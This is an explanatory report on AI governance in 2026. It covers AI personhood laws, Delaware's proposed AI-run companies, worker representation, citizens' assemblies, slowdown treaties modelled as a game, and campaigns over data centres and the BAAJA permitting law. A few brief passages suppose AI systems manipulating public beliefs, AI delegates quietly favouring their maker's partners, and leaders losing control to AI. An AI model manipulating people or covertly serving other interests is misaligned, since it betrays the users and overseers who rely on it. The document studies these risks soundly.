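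When face recognition or a similar system identifies someone from a distance, the EU's AI Act requires at least two trained people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police and border guards, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained, where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

Bullock and colleagues recommend "hybrid" institutions, in which AI does much of the work under meaningful human oversight. That is sensible, but the oversight will stay meaningful only if a law funds the extra officials it requires and protects them when they disagree with the AI.

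### May an AI own property or run a company?

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists state laws against AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and five more states had bills pending that June.

Many of these legislators weren't thinking mainly about AI. Idaho's law also covers animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. The Washington bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

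Personhood matters here because a legal person can own things, make contracts and sue. But an AI system could control property without being a legal person if it ran a company, because a company is already a legal person and whoever runs it decides what happens to its money. To prevent this, Ohio's bill, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

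In Delaware, by contrast, a draft bill would let an AI agent manage the daily affairs of a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, have their legal home there. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that an AIC could hold property, take on debts and sue or be sued. Its single owner would have to give it enough capital, but would otherwise be liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking.

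The draft has real safeguards. A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which companies to admit. Every AIC would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test. Officials could suspend it, and the programme would end after 30 months. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that if the United States gives them no legal way to operate, they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's secretary of state, would sit on the committee.

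The draft would also exempt many of AICs' filings from Delaware's public-records law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Outsiders would then learn much less from the trial than regulators would. Legislators had not introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass (Delaware General Assembly, 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*).

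Argentina's government has a similar idea but treats liability differently. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that requires each AI-run company to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter who could lose his house has a strong reason to watch what the AI does. An AIC's owner would usually risk only the capital she put in, so she could start twenty AICs, ignore them all and keep whatever the successful ones earned. If campaigners can't prevent AI-run companies, they could at least demand the Argentine rule.

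### What if AI systems have interests of their own?

The Pope objects to AI personhood on grounds of responsibility. He said machines are "tools, not persons", and that giving them rights could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reach a similar conclusion from neuroscience and law. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given how the systems are built. They argue that even conscious systems would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because leading systems work like swarms.

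They may be right about current systems, but nobody can be sure about later ones. Tony Rost's article in The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance of AI with some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for inner experience under any leading theory. He objects that the state laws have no expiry date and no way to take account of new evidence. He proposes that legislators vote again after ten years, or whenever a scientific body reports that the evidence has changed.

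Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, think American law would allow people to switch off an AI system even if it had a right to exist. They distinguish deleting a system permanently from suspending it and storing its state so that someone can restart it later. Courts already weigh one person's rights against another's safety, and they could approve a suspension in almost every dangerous case. In an emergency, officials might not have to wait for a hearing, just as they can seize rotten food and hear the owner's objections afterwards. If the system ran a power grid, doing without it would still be harder than getting legal permission to suspend it.

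Legislators could resolve much of this dispute by deciding on each right separately. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs without letting dogs vote or inherit money. A legislature could likewise require companies to store old AI systems instead of deleting them, or forbid treatment that would be cruel if the systems could suffer, while letting only people own property and manage companies. This would largely address the Pope's worry about responsibility, because a victim could still sue a human owner.

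Rost's expiry date suits the question of suffering much better than the question of power. New evidence could show that a system suffers, and the law should be able to respond. But if a ban on AI property lapsed after ten years, legislators would be reopening the question when AI companies might be far richer and voters might have far less leverage. Some writers, including Salib and Goldstein, would answer that AI systems with property have less reason to fight humans. That is a reason to study such rights carefully, but it would be far easier to grant them later than to take them back.

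### Could stronger institutions give people more say?

Limits can only prevent things, so people also need ways to get what they want, and workers have some of the best-tested ones. IPPR wants British companies to have duties to disclose and consult about AI, and to put workers on their boards. It also proposes a levy for a shared fund that would give each worker a "portable benefits wallet" to spend on training, legal help or union membership. People who change jobs often or work for themselves could then pay for representation that no single employer gives them.

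Germany has had workers on company boards for decades. In 1994 it dropped the requirement for new stock corporations, while slightly older ones had to keep a third of their seats for workers. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups and found that the seats didn't raise wages, though companies with worker directors invested more. A third of the votes evidently isn't enough for workers to take over a company, but it lets them see plans early. That may matter more with AI, since staff often learn about a new system only when it arrives.

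The German rules would also weaken as companies automated, because they depend on the number of employees. A company with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on its supervisory board. Between 501 and 2,000 employees, the share drops to a third, and smaller companies usually needn't give them any. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI would therefore escape the rule through a decision that workers wanted a say in. A levy on wages would also shrink as firms cut staff. Legislators could avoid both problems by basing the rules on a company's revenue, and could eventually give the seats to people chosen by the public.

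Citizens' assemblies don't depend on employment. Officials pick residents at random, experts brief them, and the residents discuss a question over several weekends before making recommendations. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI, and an assembly could consider such a question without its members having to worry about re-election. Harvard's Ash Center, which published their brief, notes that California has a new law meant to make its state-run deliberation programme last.

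The effect of a citizens' assembly depends on who has to act on its advice. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country lift its near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened many others. An AI campaign that wins an assembly should therefore demand a referendum, or at least a binding vote in parliament, on the assembly's recommendations.

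Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI shapes what people believe and want, any reform that gives the public more power will also make the state more responsive to AI's influence. Selecting members at random helps a little, because nobody can spend years cultivating people who haven't yet been chosen. But once chosen, members might well ask a chatbot about the subject they're considering.

AI delegates are the most speculative idea in this group. If a city published a 900-page plan for a new data centre, few residents would read it. Each resident's delegate could, and it might tell her that the plan would raise her water bill and offer to file an objection. A delegate could also negotiate with a landlord's AI or combine a tenant's complaint with her neighbours' complaints.

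If 40,000 AI delegates filed objections for residents, the city would use its own AI to read them, and soon there might be no person on either side. Richer residents might buy better delegates, and a company that built delegates could make them slightly gentler with its own partners. A law could give the makers of delegates the same duty of loyalty to their users that lawyers have to their clients, and require officials to hear some objections from residents in person. Delegates would still depend on people having rights to use, just as even the best lawyer can't help a tenant if the law lets her landlord evict her without a reason.

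### What would a slowdown need?

These institutions take years to build, so some campaigners want AI development to slow down while people build them. A company could slow down on its own, but its rivals could keep training models, so this would probably delay AI development very little.

To delay advanced AI by years, a slowdown would have to bind every company able to build the most advanced systems. This may be easier than it sounds within the United States, since the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. In July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability until 2040, partly by forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Mowshowitz's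 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a request from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies for the US government to support international tools for pacing AI. The employees asked for the tools to be ready but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The rules would also have to cover research. If governments capped only the computing power used in training, better methods would gradually make the cap ineffective. Suppose researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After three years, a company within the cap could train a system that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. Under the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. It would therefore have to police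 laboratories as well as data centres.

Their proposal would leave people free to use current, safe AI applications. That makes it easier to accept, but a slowdown aimed at future systems wouldn't stop an office from replacing its clerks with existing AI. Gradual disempowerment depends as much on how fast organisations hand over decisions as on how fast AI improves. A slowdown would help most if governments used the time to introduce reserved roles and worker representation.

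### Why rivals race even when both would rather not

Suppose two states can each limit AI or race ahead with it. Each pair of numbers in the table shows State A's outcome first, then State B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | State B limits AI | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A limits AI | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to limit AI or race to develop it, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B limits AI, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by limiting it too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting AI. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both limited AI. Two companies deciding whether to keep people in charge face the same problem, but a government can fine companies, while no government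 has authority over both the United States and China.

The result can change if the contest is repeated. Suppose each side limits AI for as long as the other does, but races permanently once it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains 2 in the first round, then loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the contest has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, there will be four more rounds on average, so the state gains 2 and can expect to lose 8. It comes out ahead by cheating only if the chance of another round is below 50%.

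This works only if the other side notices the cheating. A state that cheats undetected for four rounds gains 2 in each, and its losses start much later. Penalties, such as trade sanctions, can help even in a single round, but they also depend on detection. A penalty of 5 deters a state with an 80% chance of being caught, since the expected penalty of 4 exceeds the gain of 2, but not a state with a 20% chance, whose expected penalty is only 1.

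| Situation | What a state gains by cheating | What it can expect to lose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no penalty | 2 | 0 | Race |
| Repeated, rival notices after one round | 2 | 8 | Limit AI |
| Repeated, rival notices after four rounds | 5.9 | 4.1 | Race |
| One round, penalty of 5, 80% chance of being caught | 2 | 4 | Limit AI |
| One round, penalty of 5, 20% chance of being caught | 2 | 1 | Race |

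Repetition also helps only if the victim can retaliate. If racing for one round made a state too powerful to punish, the contest would in effect have only one round. States therefore have a better chance of agreeing while none is close to a decisive lead.

If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, these numbers may be wrong, which could affect what governments do. Suppose a state that races alone wins, but its leaders then lose control to the AI systems they used to win. Victory might be worth 2 to them instead of 5. Neither state would then want to race if it expected the other to hold back, though each would still race if it expected the other to race. With these numbers, a state should limit AI if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Inspectors would then be reassuring two governments that both wanted the deal, which is easier than catching governments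 that want to cheat.

### Two weapons treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 met most of the game's requirements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit bases at short notice, and each side stationed some permanently outside a missile factory in the other's country. By 1991 the two had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Both kept long-range missiles and submarines, so they gave up fairly little by complying, and neither could gain a decisive lead by hiding a few banned missiles.

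Even this success didn't last. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Decades of dealing with the other side did little to deter the Soviet Union from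 cheating, because it could hide what it was doing and block any penalty.

A limit on large training runs looks more like the missile treaty, because the biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city and inspectors could count the chips inside. Research into better training methods is more like biology, since a few people can do it in an ordinary office and much of it has harmless uses. A promise to keep people in charge of government would be even harder for foreign inspectors to check, because they could watch a judge sign a ruling and still not know whether she had read it.

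Rivals can sometimes agree without inspections if neither has much to gain from cheating. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Countries would be giving up more if they reserved most other roles for humans. In courts, tax offices and benefit agencies, enforcement would have to come mostly from clerks, unions and claimants within each country, who can see how decisions are really made.

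## What have campaigns over AI won and lost so far?

By early December 2026, campaigns over AI had delayed many data centres and won a few strong union contracts. Most of their wins changed where and how fast companies build AI, but left the same people in control of it. They had also just lost a fight in Congress, and that defeat weakened lawsuits, one of their main tools.

| Leverage | Demand | Result by early December 2026 | Did it change who holds power? |
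|---|---|---|---|
| Local consent | Don't build the data centre here | Many projects delayed, some stopped | Mostly not, though towns can bargain for better terms |
| Strikes | Let workers decide how AI affects their jobs | Binding contracts in film, television, games and ports | Yes, in those industries, while the contracts last |
| Elections | Elect people who will regulate AI | The AI industry's candidates lost most close races | Not yet |
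| Lawsuits | Keep the right to challenge federal approvals | Congress restricted it | Yes, against the campaigners |
| Petitions and lobbying | Pause AI, or prohibit superintelligence | Many signatures, no prohibition | No |

### Stopping data centres town by town

A few hundred residents can sometimes hold up a data centre worth billions by filling council meetings, suing, and voting out councillors who approve it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026, roughly matching the whole of 2025. For the next three months, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states.

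These totals make the groups look more successful than they were, because they count delayed projects as well as blocked ones. 10a Labs, the AI security firm behind the tracker, separated the two in its first report, covering 2023 to March 2025. Opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the same split held in the first half of 2026, they blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion total. By comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at the start of the year to spend around $650 billion between them in 2026, mostly on AI.

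Some of the blocked projects moved. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data centres. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the land for a huge complex called Project Blue. The developer carried on just outside the city limits, but with a cooling system that needs much less water. Water had been a main complaint, so the residents got part of what they wanted.

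A little arithmetic shows why this keeps happening. Suppose a developer has five suitable towns to choose from, and each has a 40% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1%

If each town is 80% likely to refuse, the chance that all five refuse rises to 33%. Local vetoes therefore have little effect on the total amount of building until nearly every town uses them, when the effect becomes large. The United States may be moving in that direction. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

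A statewide ban stops companies from building data centres in any town in the state. Legislators in 14 states proposed one in early 2026, and Data Center Watch says Maine came within a single House vote of adopting the first. Other states allow construction but impose cost requirements on companies. South Dakota's governor had signed two such laws for large data centres by late March, according to Data Center Watch.

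Residents outside the United States have used elections in the same way. The council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town, approved an enormous data centre for Meta in December 2021. A local party that opposed it won the most seats in the next election, in March 2022. Meta suspended the project within weeks and later dropped it.

All of this gives residents influence over land and water, but very little over who controls AI, because a town that stops a data centre can still have its residents' benefit claims decided by software running in the next county. Residents could use the permit process to ask for more than quieter fans and cheaper electricity, such as a public stake in the project. Few have tried, perhaps because most of them don't want the data centre at all.

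### What unions got into contracts

The clearest transfer of power came from Hollywood. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. When they asked for limits on AI, the studios offered yearly meetings to discuss technology. After 148 days the studios accepted a contract with these rules:

- AI can't count as a writer, so a studio can't use a machine's draft to cut a writer's credit or pay.
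- A studio can't make a writer use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material has to disclose it.

The same contract set a minimum number of writers for many television series. That clause got less attention than the AI rules, but it supports them. Without it, a studio could follow the AI rules and still employ just one exhausted writer who does little more than approve machine drafts.

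The contract changed who decides whether AI is used in a script. But it can't make studios order scripts, and it doesn't cover productions outside the union. It also didn't settle whether studios could train AI on writers' past work.

Actors struck for 118 days the same year and won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Video game performers were on strike from July 2024 until the next summer. Their contract lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't generate new material from their replicas. Other unions should copy this clause, because without it a company could replace striking performers with their own replicas. Of these terms, only this one directly protects the workers' leverage, which they need to defend the others.

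American dockworkers had the most leverage, because employers can't relocate a port. A three-day strike in October 2024 closed ports from Maine to Texas. The contract their union ratified in February 2025 bars fully automated equipment until 2030 and requires employers to add jobs when they introduce some new machinery. Port cranes mostly use older automation rather than AI, but this is the kind of deal that AI campaigners want. It has the usual weakness that when the contract expires, the union's bargaining position will depend on how much the ports still need its members.

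Many other American unions side with the industry on building data centres. Labour groups joined business in praising Congress's new permitting law (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Building a large data centre can employ well over a thousand electricians, pipefitters and labourers at good union wages, in places that may not have seen a project like it for decades. Once it opens, it may need only a hundred or so staff, but construction union members are used to moving to another site when a job ends.

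Some unions have also worked with AI companies. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, announced a partnership with Microsoft in December 2023 that promised workers a voice in how the company develops AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers set up a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers who understand the software can argue about it more effectively, which is a fair reason to take the money, but a union that depends on AI companies to fund its training may find it awkward to strike over their products.

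The labour movement has no common position on AI, which is unsurprising because a data centre that gives an electrician two years of work may also run the AI that replaces a call centre worker.

### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' main aim in Washington has been a single national law that stops states from writing their own. They came close in 2025, when Republican leaders put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. Governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups from both parties objected, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That win affected who holds power, because it left all fifty state legislatures able to regulate AI. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

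Both sides then prepared for the congressional elections of November 2026 by forming super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposed most state regulation. Public First, which received $20 million from Anthropic, supported regulation. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, and campaigners who welcomed Public First's help were relying on Anthropic, a company they might later want to restrain.

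The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis, adds that $21.3 million of this went on one candidate, Alex Bores. He had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature, and the governor had signed a weakened version. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

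It is hard to tell whether industry spending cost Bores the seat. The $21.3 million includes money spent for him as well as against him, and Lasher was a well-connected former aide to the retiring congressman. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but it may also have discouraged legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills.

The general election went badly for the industry. Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the result "a crushing blow". White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency committees together and finds that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees had spent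 $74.7 million on the losers in those races and $28.3 million on the winners. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that they could still claim an unbeaten record in safe seats.

These figures can't show that voters were punishing AI, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and anyone who had backed Republicans in close races that year would have a poor record. White's totals are also weak evidence about AI money alone, since the Intercept found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point. It may have been saving the money, or it may have noticed that its support was starting to embarrass candidates.

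There is better evidence that data centres mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger about them helped to shape key races. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that they also came up in local ballot measures around the country. Ballot measures have an advantage over electing a friendly candidate because voters decide the question themselves. But these contests were mostly about whether to build, so even winning all of them would not have settled who controls what companies had already built.

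The new members of Congress were due to take their seats in January 2027. The old Congress still had two months to work with.

### Why did a permitting law draw protests?

On 3 December 2026, a month after the election, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Much of it concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which since 1970 has made federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Opponents could sue if the study was poor, and a judge could cancel the approval. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out what changed:

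- Opponents must sue within 150 days. They used to have up to six years.
- For new projects, only people who allege direct harm and who raised the issue during the public comment period can sue.
- A judge who finds a flaw can send the study back to the agency, but the builders can keep working in the meantime.

The last change reduces opponents' leverage the most. In a sample of appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the lawsuits delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. The delay gave opponents something to bargain with. Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $5 million. A lawsuit that could stop construction for 15 months could then cost it $75 million, so it has good reason to offer the neighbours $20 million worth of changes. If the developer can keep building during the case, the lawsuit costs it little more than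 legal fees, and it has no reason to offer them anything.

Although the text isn't mainly about data centres, Blum considers it "very much a data center bill", because electricity is the biggest obstacle to building them and the law speeds up power lines, pipelines and power stations. It also requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need, which many opponents of data centres had asked for. Edwards cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, that this would bring in about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than existing policy. That is a useful sum for households worried about their bills, but the extra $3.5 billion a year is about half of 1% of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026.

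Opponents decided within hours of the bill's release to tie it to data centres, according to a leaked transcript described by Heatmap News. In *Stop the Dirty Data Center Deal!*, New York Communities for Change urged people to protest at the Brooklyn home of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, and complained that the sponsors wanted a vote straight after the election, when few people would be watching. The Indypendent's *New Yorkers Tell Schumer* (2026) covered one gathering there. Pak (2026), in *Protestors return to Schumer's apartment*, counted thirty or forty people at another on 10 November. On 30 November police arrested 23 protesters at the office of Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, according to CBS News' *23 arrested at protest outside Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' Brooklyn office*. Gumm (2026), in *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*, reports that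 more than 120 legal scholars also asked the House to amend the bill or vote it down.

The protesters had picked the right targets, because the bill needed Democratic votes to pass. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 with the support of 15 Democrats, including Schumer, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Without them it would have had 47 votes, well short of the 60 needed to end debate. The House passed it by 249 to 176, and it would have failed by 203 to 222 if the 46 Democrats who voted yes had voted no. But thirty people protesting outside an apartment building put little pressure on a senator, especially when clean energy companies, oil companies and unions are all asking him to vote the other way. Republican leaders also prevented a vote on an amendment to ban data centres on public land.

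AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the law a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that overrides the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over it. That is partly right, because states will need much stronger evidence to refuse a project on water quality grounds. But none of the changes Joule Post lists takes away a town's power to refuse to rezone a field, and residents have stopped many data centres by opposing rezoning.

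Of all the results in 2026, this one most clearly changed the balance of power. People who live near a federal project lost much of their ability to delay it, which shifted power to developers and federal agencies. The outgoing Congress passed the measure even though voters had just elected a new one that was less likely to agree to it.

### Calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence

Movements that object to advanced AI itself have asked for much more and have less to bargain with. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company agreed to the pause.

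The institute made a different demand in October 2025. Its new statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people had soon signed.

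The condition about public buy-in makes this a demand about power as well as safety, because it would give the public a veto over the most important decision AI companies make. The statement doesn't specify who would measure buy-in or enforce the veto. That vagueness probably helped unite Bannon with people who agree with him about little else, but legislators would have to settle those questions to turn the statement into law, and settling them would divide its supporters again.

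AI companies can ignore signatures without consequence, so smaller groups have looked for ways to apply pressure. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations and lobbies politicians for an international pause. In June 2025 its supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, accusing the company of releasing a model without publishing the safety information it had promised. Sixty British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that August. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

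ControlAI, another group in London, has mainly lobbied members of parliament, briefing them one by one and asking them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had done so. The governing Labour Party had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, but a year and a half after the election, ministers still hadn't introduced a bill.

None of these campaigns has changed who holds power. They have made it respectable for politicians to talk about the subject, which matters if an accident or scandal suddenly creates demand for legislation. Public pressure helped bring about a pause in nuclear testing from late 1958 to 1961, but campaigners got a treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis. A movement that can't withhold votes, labour or permits is relying on other people's fear, and it can't control the timing of that fear.

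### How much do voters care?

The public is mostly on the campaigners' side. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Those questions are easy to agree with. Someone who says they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction may only be thinking of films they have seen. Neither question mentions a trade-off, such as higher prices or letting China get ahead, and people's answers might change if it did. The question about living near a data centre is more concrete, and its 29-point jump in a year is harder to dismiss.

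Opinion also varies a lot between countries. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries asked people whether products and services that use AI make them excited, and whether they make them nervous. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. A campaign for a worldwide pause would therefore have to win over countries where the public is fairly pleased with AI.

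Polls about AI alone can't show how many people would change their vote because of it. In the midterms, voters mostly experienced AI through their electricity bills. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News links the Democratic wave to anger over both data centres and rising power prices, and the two are hard to separate. But an issue can affect the result even if few voters rank it first. If three voters in every hundred switch sides over it, all in the same direction, a candidate who would have won 52 to 48 loses 49 to 51.

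These voters want cheaper electricity and no noisy data center behind the school. A politician can give them both without addressing who controls AI, which is a problem for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment. BAAJA's sponsors could fairly claim to be offering cheaper electricity.

### The industry's case

AI companies and their allies think much of this opposition does more harm than good. They point to construction jobs, investment and tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, gets over a third of its general revenue from them, so it can keep other taxes lower. The tax argument is strong for a county that negotiates well, but weaker where officials have already waived the taxes to attract the project.

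Developers also have a good case against the old permitting rules. If agencies win 71% of the lawsuits over energy projects, then most of the delay came from challenges that courts rejected. The delays affected wind and solar farms too. Joule Post cites research from Resources for the Future, a think tank, in which projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to start operating, against 38 for those that didn't, though contentious projects might have been slower anyway. Wind and solar companies supported BAAJA because they need new power lines to carry electricity from windy and sunny places to cities. There is a tradeoff between clean power and strong rights to sue, which the protesters seldom admitted.

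Leading the Future argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down and help China. Large companies already cope with differing state laws on insurance, cars and privacy, so the burden is easy to exaggerate, though it would be heavier for a start-up with six employees. The argument about China is more serious, because two countries may race even when both would prefer not to, but it supports an international agreement at least as well as leaving AI companies alone.

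A ban on new data centres could benefit companies that have already built theirs, because it leaves existing ones running. If computing power becomes scarce, its price will rise, and universities, small firms and public agencies will struggle to pay for it before Microsoft or Google does. This objection should worry campaigners more than the others, although the largest companies have little reason to raise it.
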